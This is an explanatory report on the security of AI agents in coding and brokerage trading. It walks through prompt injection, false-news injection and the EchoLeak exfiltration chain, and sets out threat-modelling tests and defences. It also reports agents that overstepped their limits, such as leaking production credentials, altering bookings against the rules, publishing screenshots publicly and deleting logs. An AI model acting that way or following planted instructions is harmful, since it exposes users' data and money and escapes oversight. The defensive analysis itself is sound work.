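# Security of AI Components in Software and Trading Systems

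## How AI components work in software and trading, and how they fail

An AI component is a part of a software system that depends on a language model. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text, code or structured decisions from the text it receives. Software companies use AI components to write, test and release code, and traders and brokerage customers use them to read market news and place orders. Securing these components means keeping confidential data away from the wrong people, stopping outsiders from steering the components, and containing the components' own mistakes before they damage data or lose money. Much of this is ordinary software security, such as access rights and encryption. That kind of security can usually rely on a program doing what its code specifies, but nobody has written a comparable specification of what a language model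 does with a given text.

### From text to action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, until its predictions fit human writing. Further training makes the model more likely to follow instructions. The same request can produce different answers because the software usually picks among the likely tokens partly at random.

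A model's context is all the text it reads for one response, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, documents, and the results of earlier steps. The model itself keeps nothing between responses. Product "memory" is text that the software saves and inserts into a later context, so a false note can persist for days, often with no sign that it came from a web page rather than the owner.

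A model on its own only produces text. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that ordinary software carries out. *Trading with your agent*, a support page from the American retail broker Robinhood, lists several tools. `get_portfolio` returns the account's value, `review_equity_order` simulates a share order and returns warnings, `place_equity_order` submits the order, and `cancel_equity_order` withdraws it. If a customer asks to buy $200 of Ford stock, the model produces the name of a tool and its inputs, such as a ticker symbol and an amount. Software outside the model sends the request to the broker and adds the broker's reply to the model's context as text, and the model uses it to produce the next step. An agent is a language model connected to tools in this way so that it can take several steps towards a goal.

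Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data that others publish. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, originally developed it, according to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*. The publisher runs a server that offers a list of tools, each with a name and a description, and the agent's software puts the list into the context for the model to choose from. Because the model reads the descriptions, whoever writes them has some influence over the agent. The list also limits what the agent can do through the server. If a broker's server has no tool for placing orders, an agent cannot place one through it, whatever the model produces. This limit is a deterministic check, a rule that ordinary code enforces outside the model and that gives the same result for the same input.

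### The trading terms

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated amount of an asset. A market order trades at the best current price, and a limit order trades only at a stated price or better. A position is the amount of an asset that an account holds. Buying power is the amount the account can currently spend on new purchases, including any money the broker will lend.

A backtest replays a trading strategy on historical data to estimate how it would have done. Two numbers usually summarise the result. The Sharpe ratio relates reward to risk:

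Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) ÷ volatility

The risk-free rate is roughly what short-term government debt pays, and volatility is the standard deviation of the returns. A strategy that returns 9% a year on average, with a risk-free rate of 4% and a volatility of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its earlier peak. An account that grows from $20,000 to $25,000 and then drops back to $20,000 has a drawdown of 20%, even though the owner still has the original $20,000.

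### Two invented systems

Two imaginary agents serve as examples from here on. One is a coding agent at a small software company. It reads the company's repository (a project's files and their history) and installs packages (reusable code that other people publish). It also holds a deployment token, a secret string that lets anyone who has it put a new version of the company's software into service.

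The trading agent works for a private investor. It reads news from the open web and places share orders in an account with $20,000 of buying power. The investor has asked it to react quickly when news changes the outlook for a company whose shares the account holds.

Both agents use material that anyone can publish, such as a package or a news story, and can take actions from which only the company or the investor stands to lose.

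### Why one stream of text is hard to secure

A language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. That sequence can contain the developer's rules, the owner's request and a paragraph from an unknown website, and the model cannot reliably identify who wrote each part.

Database programmers met a similar problem decades ago and largely solved it. Suppose a website lets staff look up a customer, and the program builds its database query by pasting whatever the user types between two quotation marks:

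`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '…'`

An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` into a box that searches for customers by name. The first quotation mark closes the name early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the query. Since '1' always equals '1', the condition holds for every row, and the database returns the whole customer list. This is called SQL injection, after the query language. The standard remedy is the parameterised query. The program first sends the query with a placeholder for the name, and supplies the name only after the database has worked out the query's structure. Because that structure is already fixed, the database treats the attacker's input only as a name, which matches no customer.

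Language models have no equivalent step. Developers do mark the parts of a context with special tokens that show where the user's message or a tool's result begins, and model makers train their models to give some parts more weight than others. This helps, but the markers are in the same sequence as everything else, and training only makes the model more likely to follow them, whereas the database's separation is built into how it processes a query. If a developer adds a warning to ignore any commands in the following document, that warning is also just text in the sequence. Wang and Saxena (2026) note in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, drawing on earlier tests, that planted instructions still succeed against models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations.

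Agents are useful largely because they act on what they read, so training models to ignore every instruction outside the owner's request would make them much less useful. A coding agent that finds a note in the repository about running the tests before each release should run them. The online broker eToro relies on the same ability when it signs customers up. Its *For the First Time, You Can Let Your AI Agent Trade* describes a setup in which customers tell their agent to fetch a file from eToro's website and follow the instructions in it. The customer has authorised that file, but a hostile file would reach the model by the same route and could look much the same. The two files differ in whether their author has the authority to instruct the agent, which the model cannot determine from the text alone. Engineers can restore part of the missing separation between authorised and unauthorised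 instructions outside the model, by restricting which tool calls the surrounding software will carry out.

### Leakage, manipulation and mishandling

Leakage occurs when confidential information reaches someone who should not have it. Suppose the coding agent cannot get a release to work and asks for help on a public forum, attaching the full error log, which contains the deployment token. Anyone who reads the post can then use the token to replace the company's software.

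Manipulation means that an outsider changes what a component does by changing what it reads. For example, a stranger files a bug report against the company's project and writes that the maintainers require running a script before any repair. The script is at an address the stranger controls. The coding agent reads the report and runs the script.

Mishandling is when the component damages or misuses data or money without any outsider's involvement. For example, the trading agent sends an order for $500 of shares, and the connection drops before a confirmation arrives. The agent resends the order seven times, and the connection drops each time. All eight orders reached the broker, so the investor now owns $4,000 of a stock that was meant to be a small holding.

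One incident can fall into more than one category, since an outsider may manipulate an agent to make it leak information. The distinction still matters because a defence against one category may do nothing about another. For example, a perfect filter for hostile text would not have stopped the eight orders. American regulators have given accidents much attention. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, named AI agents as a new risk area in its 2026 report, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. The risks it lists include agents acting without human approval, exceeding what the user intended or accidentally leaking sensitive data, all of which can happen without an attacker.

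Manipulation takes two forms that call for different defences. Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though the writer has no authority to instruct the model. It is indirect when the text arrives inside a document, web page or tool result, as with the stranger's bug report. Information injection is false content presented as evidence, which misleads an agent without instructing it.

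A fabricated news story about a company in a trading agent's portfolio can cause a loss in two ways. If the page contains a hidden line telling AI assistants to sell the stock, the attack is indirect prompt injection, and a filter can look for the command. If the page only reports, falsely, that the police have arrested the chief executive, the attack is information injection. The agent sells because its owner asked it to react to news, and a filter that searches for commands can't prevent this because the page contains none. Preventing it requires checking whether the story is true. Wang and Saxena draw a similar line in their analysis of 15 published designs for trading agents, treating the corruption of market information as one threat and attacks on the agent itself, including prompt injection, as another. Three models they tested sold an entire position in response to one fake headline.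 Coding agents face information injection too. For example, a web page might present an attacker's package as the official successor to an abandoned one.

### Agents in brokerage accounts

Until recently, setting up a trading agent required the ability to program a connection to a broker. In 2026, trading agents became a consumer product.

Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May. According to the launch statement (Robinhood, 2026), the agent trades from an account separate from the rest of the customer's portfolio and can use only the money the customer deposits there. At first, agents could trade only shares. The customer is notified of each trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap.

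Isolating the agent in a dedicated account protects the customer's money much better than their information. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can place trades only in the dedicated account, but it can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and order history. If an investor keeps $20,000 in the agent's account and a larger sum elsewhere at Robinhood, a manipulated agent could lose the $20,000 and leak the details of all the accounts. Whatever the agent reads also goes to the company that runs the model. Robinhood warns that this data then leaves its security environment and falls under the other company's terms.

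Whether the customer must approve each trade depends on how they set up the agent. An outside agent can trade without confirmation if its owner has told it to. In September, Robinhood announced a version inside its own app that needs no technical setup and requires the customer to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off (Robinhood, 2026). In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) put the potential audience at roughly 29 million customers and found it unclear who would be liable when an agent goes wrong. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, disclaims any supervision or auditing of outside agents and leaves the risk of their orders with the customer.

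Use is substantial but easy to overstate. By Robinhood's count, customers had opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts by 29 September, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts described the second figure as agents "transacting", but a tool use may be only a share price check, so the average of about 200 uses per account per day is a poor guide to the number of trades. The accounts also hold modest sums. On the October earnings call, which 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026) gives in Chinese, chief executive Vlad Tenev put their assets at more than $250 million and pointed out that every account starts at zero, so customers had chosen to move the money in. That is roughly $1,700 per account, using the September count, and well under 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform.

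Kirui (2026), in *eToro Lets Investors Delegate Trades to AI Agents*, reported eToro's launch on 26 March, two months before Robinhood's. eToro's agent trades in a separate portfolio, with a minimum of $200, through an access key specific to that portfolio.

Other brokers have set different limits. IG Australia gave ChatGPT read-only access to its platform in late May, according to Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude, Letting AI Draft Trades*. Interactive Brokers (2026) followed on 1 June by letting AI connect to clients' existing accounts rather than a separately funded one. The AI drafts orders, and the client must approve each one before it goes to market. By late July the broker accepted any AI tool that supports MCP, as Bulusu (2026) reports in *Interactive Brokers adds MCP-compatible AI tool integration for traders*. Requiring approval protects the whole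 portfolio, but only while clients read what they approve, whereas a separate account limits the loss even when nobody is watching.

In August, Webull also offered connectors that let ChatGPT, Claude and Grok review an account, and a command-line program that lets agents trade shares, options, futures and cryptocurrencies, according to Benzinga's *Webull Launches Native Connectors For ChatGPT, Claude And Grok*. The same month, Germany's Scalable Capital became the first European bank to let customers place real trades from ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* (2026). Public and Coinbase also accept customers' agents.

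Charles Schwab has been the most cautious. In October it outlined a limited trial in which traders can connect one AI model through MCP. *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Schwab keeps control of the login and bars the model from moving client funds. Later that month its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm was blocking agents that try to log in to accounts on clients' behalf (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). The two policies are consistent, because an agent that signs in with a client's password can do whatever the client can do on the website, while the broker's own server limits an agent to the listed tools.

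## Mapping what a component can read, change and send

Before engineers can restrict an agent's tool calls, they need to know which calls it can make, whose permissions it uses, and whose text could prompt those calls. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of agents in healthcare, first identifies the assets an agent can reach, then the attackers who could use the agent to read or alter them. This order is practical because a company can list its own databases and bank accounts far more completely than it can list the texts a stranger might write.

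### Taking the inventory

The inventory lists every model, prompt, tool, credential, memory store and vendor. A credential is anything that proves identity to another system, such as a password or the coding agent's deployment token. The agent's prompts include the instructions the developer types and any standing instructions in the repository's files. Its tools include the command line and the package installer. Its vendors are the company that runs the model, the company that hosts the repository, and the publisher of each plug-in.

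OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends also recording each agent's accountable owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The location of the harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, context and tools, also matters. Even a harness that runs on a company laptop may send file contents and tool results to the model's provider.

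Each vendor's entry should list what that vendor controls. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of large AI developers, divides responsibility among model developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool providers and users, because each has access to different layers. For example, the investor with the trading agent can revoke the agent's access key but cannot retrain its model.

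### Drawing and marking the data flows

The next step is to draw a diagram with an arrow for every movement of data. Most tools need two arrows, since the model sends a request and then reads the result. Memory also needs two, one for saving notes and one for reading them back.

Each input then gets a mark showing who can write to it, and a single source may need more than one. *Trident* (2026), a proposed defence against indirect prompt injection, treats an email's body as open to attackers but trusts the sender's address recorded by the mail server. The issue tracker assigns a bug report's number and date, while a stranger writes its text. A summary in memory should carry the mark of the least trusted text that went into it. The model's own output needs caution too. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, classes the model as an untrusted code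 generator whose output other software must validate before running it.

The map records how secret each data store's contents are and whether the owner could repair a leak. A company can replace a leaked deployment token within minutes, but it can't make leaked customer records secret again.

Finally, the map marks whether each action can be undone. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security agency, described an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. Some actions are only partly reversible. The software company can restore the previous version of its product, but it can't retrieve data that a bad version has already sent out. The trading agent can cancel an order only before it executes. After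 that, it can only make an opposite trade at the price available then.

OpenAI's term "maximum completed effect" combines these marks into the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. A coding agent that can release software itself has a much larger maximum completed effect than one that needs a person to approve each release. But requiring approval for one action doesn't restrict the others. An agent that has read a confidential file but needs permission to send an email may have another way to disclose the file.

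### Two tests for dangerous combinations

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) proposes a quick test for the risk of data theft, which is to check whether an agent combines three things: the ability to read private data, contact with content that outsiders can write, and a channel for sending data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content, and the agent may fetch the private data and send it out.

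A single tool can supply all three ingredients. Willison's example is the MCP server of GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. An agent using that server could read public issues that anyone could file, read private repositories, and propose a code change that exposed the private material. More often, users create the combination by connecting tools from different publishers, so the test has to cover everything an agent can access at once. Both running examples have all three, since even a request for a web page can carry data to the site's owner.

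Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not operate without a person's approval or another reliable check. This rule takes its form from a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser, which lets developers combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, compares the guideline with the trifecta.

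Meta's rule is broader than Willison's test in two ways. Property C includes changing state, so deleting a file or buying shares counts even if no data leaves. Property B includes sensitive systems as well as private data. The rule also applies to a session, which lets designers change an agent's access partway through. An agent can search the web without access to anything sensitive, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. For a coding agent with access to production systems, Meta suggests removing property A by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. That would be hard for the coding agent here, whose work includes public bug reports and other people's packages.

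Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of state changes because the trifecta covers only data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram labelling the combination of A and C "safe", because an agent that acts on hostile text can do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B could change things only in isolation from production. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends on correctly judging which systems matter, and it gives little guidance on how to do so.

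### What both tests miss

If the trading agent receives news through a fixed feed and can contact only the broker, it passes Willison's test, because it has no practical way to send data to an attacker. But a false report of a chief executive's arrest can still make it sell the company's shares.

The agent fails Meta's rule because placing an order changes state, so the investor must approve each trade. But an investor who has read the same false report may well approve the trade. The investor could instead remove C by letting the agent only recommend trades. That design satisfies the rule, but a bad recommendation can cost as much as a bad order if the investor follows it. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against misinformation in an agent's response and classes this as a lower-consequence outcome. That classification is more plausible for an email assistant than for an investment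 adviser.

The two tests also don't cover mishandling, such as the trading agent's duplicate orders or the changes to the gym's bookings. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule does not solve.

### Attackers by what they can do

An attacker who can only post publicly can still do serious damage. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes how a prompt to the AI component that sorted incoming issues was enough to compromise production releases of Cline, a coding tool.

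Someone who can edit the repository, such as a contractor or a thief with an employee's login, can write text that looks like the project's own guidance. In an example from OpenAI, a repository contains instructions for a coding agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test.

The publisher of a plug-in can exploit the names and descriptions of its tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that attackers can publish malicious tools under familiar-looking names and that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

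An attacker who compromises a vendor can alter a tool that the company has already approved. The system in *Why Trust Your Agent?* limits each agent to a list of permitted tools, which blocks any new tool that a compromised server offers. The list would not detect a change in what a permitted tool does.

Insiders may be able to misuse an agent's permissions without a technical attack. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical employee who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee's do not.

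These differences matter when a buyer compares defences. *Trident* assumes an attacker who knows the defence's design and can write any text into emails, web pages and files, but cannot modify the tools or the policies. It also assumes that the user is trustworthy. Stopping that attacker does not show that a defence would protect against a compromised vendor or a dishonest employee.

### The two examples in one table

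Each row below follows one input to the worst action it could cause, assuming the coding agent's token reaches production. The last row has no attacker and is included so that the map also covers mishandling.

| Agent | Input | Possible writer | Worst action | Maximum loss | First control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Bug report | Anyone with an account on the tracker | Release altered software | Every customer's data | A token that cannot reach production |
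| Coding | Package | Its publisher, or a thief with the publisher's login | Copy out the source code and the token | The source code and everything the token opens | A list of approved packages and versions |
| Trading | News story | Anyone with a website | Buy a worthless share or sell a good one cheaply | $20,000 plus the shares already held | A daily limit on orders, outside the model |
| Trading | Missing confirmation | Nobody: the connection dropped | Repeat an order | $20,000 in an unwanted share | An order number that the broker accepts only once |

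The loss in the third row exceeds the account's $20,000 of buying power because the agent can also sell the existing shares and spend the proceeds. The figure assumes that the agent cannot borrow or bet on falling prices. If it could borrow, the investor could end up owing the broker money. Limiting the size of each order would not reduce the maximum loss, because the agent could place many small orders. The first control therefore has to limit the day's total trading.

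Which of the coding agent's risks matter most depends heavily on what its token can access. Suppose the token opens only staging, a private copy of the service that the company uses for tests and fills with invented customers. An altered release would then take perhaps an afternoon to rebuild. Theft of the source code would be the most serious risk, because the company cannot get a stolen copy back, so it should start by controlling where the agent can send data.

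If the same token also reaches production, an altered release ranks first among the risks instead of last. The attacker's code could read real customers' data, and anyone able to file a bug report might start the attack. The model, the inputs and the possible attackers are the same in both cases. Removing production access is therefore worth doing before filtering bug reports, although the agent would still fail the Rule of Two because the source code is private.

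### The layers a trading agent adds

A trading agent's map has to extend into the financial system. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey the security of agentic commerce, in which agents buy, sell and pay. Besides the model's reasoning and its tools, they identify these layers:

- custody, or control of the assets and the keys that move them
- settlement, the final exchange of money and assets
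- oracles, the feeds that supply prices and other outside facts
- identity
- compliance with financial law
- the protocols through which agents deal with one another

For each pair of layers, they then asked whether a compromise in one could cause harm in the other while bypassing the second layer's defences. They identified 12 routes of attack.

Two of the routes are easy to confuse on a diagram. In one, a tool supplies a false price and the agent makes a bad decision. In the other, the agent correctly decides to buy 10 shares, but a compromised tool changes the order to 1,000 on its way to the broker. A second price source helps against the false price but not against the altered order. The investor has to catch the altered order by comparing what the agent issued with what the broker received. In a third route, a feed drifts by amounts too small to look suspicious in any single trade,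 and the losses accumulate.

Mao and colleagues consider four attack routes the most immediate: injected prompts that trigger transactions, false data from tools, altered orders and compromised plug-ins. They regard two others as speculative, a backdoor in the model that defeats spending checks and the use of regulatory gaps for money laundering. Their classification seems reproducible. Two people who independently assigned layers to a sample of only 17 examples agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This agreement does not measure how often the attacks occur.

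The survey concentrates on blockchains and payments made through programming interfaces, so a brokerage customer has to adapt it. The broker normally handles custody and settlement, but the customer's map must still include the agent's access key, every price and news feed, and the broker's record of executed orders.

### Signs that a map is incomplete

Credentials inherited from a person are a common source of errors in the map. If a developer starts the coding agent under their own login, the agent may be able to open everything the developer can, including systems its task doesn't require. The inventory should record everything that login opens. The Australian guidance describes a procurement agent whose permissions the organisation reviewed only at launch. An attacker who compromised a minor tool gained the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs looked legitimate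 because a trusted agent had taken the actions.

Unlisted plug-ins and agents are another sign. The guidance recommends regularly comparing the register of approved agents with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key missing from the register. Checking configuration files is a poor substitute, because agents can start sub-agents and tools can load new packages during a task.

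A list of names can also stay correct while the permissions of the tools on it change. OpenAI warns that a connector that can only read today may gain a write action in an update, and recommends blocking new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them. To notice such a change, the company needs a saved copy of each tool's description and permitted actions. For the trading agent, the company can also compare the broker's records with the agent's log. An order with no matching tool call means that another program or person can trade in the account, or that the log is incomplete.

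## Keeping confidential data from leaking

On a data-flow map, the arrows that leave the company show where confidential data can escape. A connection to a website is an obvious example. Less obviously, every request to a hosted model sends the vendor a copy of the context, and an encrypted connection reveals some information even to people who can't decrypt it.

### What the model's vendor receives

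The harness usually resends the whole context at every step. If the coding agent opens a file of customer records early in a long task, the vendor may receive those records dozens of times. The vendor may log prompts and answers, for example to investigate abuse. The contract determines how long the vendor keeps them, which employees may read them, and whether it may train models on them.

The basic control is a business account with short retention. Some vendors offer zero retention, meaning they store no prompts or answers once the model has responded. Not every customer can get this, and it rules out features that depend on stored conversations. A court can also order a vendor to keep data longer than its contract allows. In May 2025 the court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order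 did not affect business customers with zero retention, since OpenAI held no logs of theirs.

Retention terms protect only people who use the company's account. Cyberhaven, a data-security vendor, cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, in which 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices and 67% of those users connected through non-corporate accounts. Source code was the most common type of data sent to unauthorised models, at 28%. In an early case, Samsung employees gave a chatbot source code and an internal recording. Such material enters a model only if the vendor later trains on it, although UpGuard writes that it became training data the moment the employees sent it.

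A company can also redact prompts by removing confidential strings before the request leaves its systems. Software can easily recognise an access key with a fixed prefix, but it is much worse at recognising that a paragraph describes an unannounced merger. Redaction also makes the answer worse if it removes something the task needs.

### Credentials drawn into the context

Agents often find credentials because people leave them in files. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells tools that detect such secrets, counts 28,649,024 new ones in public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Public commits grew by 43%, however, so the number of secrets per commit fell. Secrets for AI services rose by 81% to 1,275,105, which is still under 5% of the total.

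The same research found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 still worked when GitGuardian tested them. Popular setup guides tell users to put keys in these files. Radware's *The New .env* reports hundreds of public projects with a live password or key in the instructions file that coding agents read.

In GitGuardian's most quoted comparison, 3.2% of the commits co-written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a secret in 2025, against 1.5% of all public commits. Two details in the full report weaken the comparison. From April, Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as the human ones, so the rate per line may have been similar. The monthly figures also peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, slightly below the yearly average of 3.2%, so the two figures can't measure the same thing. The trend is more informative. By December the rate had fallen to 13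 per 1,000, level with commits by people alone, although Claude Code's commits had also shrunk to human length by then.

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It also analysed data from 6,943 machines that a malicious package had searched for secrets. Of these machines, 44% contained more than ten secrets, and each working secret appeared in about eight places. A coding agent that runs under a developer's login can usually read all of those places.

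Confidential data can leak without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reported on 22 November that an AI coding assistant had failed to find its configuration file during a routine code review. It then collected all the variables on the computer and exposed credentials, including live production passwords and human-resources tokens. The assistant had also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. Its output included an admission of the leak. Such an admission is a useful warning, but the harness's log of commands and outgoing requests is better evidence of what happened, because a model can describe steps it never took.

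Environment variables make this mistake easy. They are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts, and developers often keep keys in them rather than in code. A command that lists the variables prints every value, including those the agent wasn't looking for. *Let's Call It Compromised Engineering* (Goldsmith, 2026) describes how an agent that investigates failed tests can run such a command as its first tool call. The harness then sends the output to the vendor with the next request.

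The harness can prevent this by starting the agent with only the variables that its task needs, though some builds will fail until somebody adds a missing variable. The restriction doesn't protect files, which can hold secrets that nobody deliberately put there. For example, when a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the command in a local settings file. Any password in the command is saved too, and the developer may later publish the file with the project. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in these files on public GitHub, and another 1,160 in older versions, shared settings and saved chats. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) gives a higher total for the same investigation, 2,539 secrets across 1,994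 repositories.

### Letting an agent use a key without reading it

A credential broker is a program that holds the real keys and adds them to requests after they leave the agent. Suppose the coding agent needs to deploy a test version to the staging server. It sends the broker a request naming the server and the action. The broker checks that this agent may perform that action, attaches the deployment token, forwards the request and returns the reply without the token. The token never enters the model's context, so the model can't paste it into a forum post. Dodds (2026) argues for this arrangement in *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents*, on behalf of a company that sells it.

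Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) warns that if a user types a key into the chat for the model to pass on, a malicious tool server can take it from the conversation history.

Someone has to set up the broker for every service, and the broker keeps the keys in one place, where one flaw can expose many of them. GitGuardian found a bug in Smithery, a site that hosts MCP servers, that exposed more than 3,000 servers and the secrets of thousands of customers. A broker also gives much less protection to the services than to the keys. GitGuardian points out elsewhere that an attacker who manipulates an agent into using its access doesn't need to steal the credential. If the coding agent's broker will release software to production on request, the attacker can have the agent make that request.

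Short-lived tokens limit the damage when a credential leaks. A token that expires after 15 minutes is useless to somebody who finds it in a log the next day. Long-lived ones remain dangerous for years, since 64% of the working secrets that GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. However, long tasks must renew their short-lived tokens, and the service that issues them becomes a target. Expiry does little against an automated attack. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test by the security firm Adversa AI in which a web page made GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent running without approval prompts, send a file of production secrets to the tester's server in 28 seconds. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts and two others refused, but with automatic model selection the user doesn't see which model is running.

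### EchoLeak, one step at a time

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's data. According to the United Nations University, Copilot could draw on emails, stored files and Teams conversations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* states that researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft completed its fix in May. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence of malicious use.

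The EchoLeak attack needed one email and no click from the victim, and defenders had a chance to stop it at every step. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) analyses the attack as a case study.

1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions worded as if for a human reader. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions does not flag it. Excluding outside mail from Copilot's search would have ended the attack here, although Copilot could then no longer answer questions about customers' emails.

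2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot's search judges the email relevant and puts it into the context beside internal documents. An attacker can improve the odds by covering many topics in a long email. The control is to keep outside text and confidential documents in separate contexts, at the cost of questions that need both.

3. The model follows the email's instructions. It selects sensitive information from the context and writes it into a web address that belongs to the attacker. Code outside the model could refuse to put any text derived from confidential documents into an external address. This requires software that tracks where each piece of text came from, which is difficult once a model has rewritten it.

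4. Copilot normally removes external links from its answers, but its filter misses a less common way of writing them. The filter should have worked on the finished page, after the software had converted every form of link into the same structure.

5. The address is for an image, so the employee's browser requests it automatically, and the request carries the data. Never loading images from addresses in a model's output would have broken this step. Users would lose a few pictures.

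6. The browser accepts images only from approved sites. One approved Microsoft service, however, fetches other addresses on request, and it passes the data on to the attacker. Microsoft could have removed from the approved list any service that forwards requests to arbitrary sites, though other features may depend on that service.

Microsoft already had defences at steps 1, 4 and 6. The classifier and the link filter screened for familiar forms of attack, and the approved list checked only the first destination. The control at step 5 is the most attractive of the six because it is deterministic, requires few resources and doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. It would not stop data leaking by other routes, such as a link that the employee clicks. Willison, who described EchoLeak as another instance of the lethal trifecta, had already seen related link-based data theft in about a dozen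 products.

### Restricting where an agent can connect

An outbound allowlist is a list of the destinations that an agent's environment may contact. All outgoing traffic must pass through a program called a proxy, which blocks traffic to any other destination. For the coding agent, the list might contain the model's vendor, the repository host and one package registry. Such a list would have stopped delivery to the unknown server in Adversa's test, whatever the model did. Companies have to maintain the list, because builds fail whenever a project needs a site that isn't on it.

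But a site on the allowlist can hold other people's accounts as well as the company's. In September 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reported a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. Developers had asked their agents to show how a change looked before and after. GitHub's command-line program could not attach images to a proposed change (Heaton, 2026, *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*), so the agents created new public repositories, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them. An allowlist that includes GitHub would not block these uploads. Scanners missed the leak because they read text rather than pictures. In 93% of the cases, the screenshots were under employees' personal usernames, outside the accounts that companies usually check.

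A list of approved sites does not stop an attacker who can get an agent to upload data to the attacker's account on one of those sites. Canyon Road, a vendor of agent security software, lists a March 2026 case, "Claudy Day", in which hidden instructions made an agent send data out through a file service at an allowed address.

It helps to give the proxy more precise rules, such as allowing uploads only to the company's own repositories and blocking the creation of public ones. The proxy can also tie each key to a destination. According to DZone, an OpenAI key is normal in a request to OpenAI but suspect in a request to any other site. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to apply such rules, because encrypted traffic reveals little more than the name of the site. Decryption exposes every secret in that traffic to the proxy, so the proxy itself needs strong protection.

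### Memory and caches shared between users

Data can also leak from one customer to another within the same service. In March 2023, a bug in a caching library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour period. The leak happened because a cache (a store of recent results) returned data to the wrong user, and the language model played no part in it.

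A company that builds an agent for several clients can use ordinary code to keep the agent's memory of each client separate. The software should select which notes to load using the client's identity from the login, not from the model's tool call, because injected text could make the model request another client's notes. Separate storage requires the company to maintain common knowledge in more than one place. The separation also fails if somebody saves a summary that combines several clients' information.

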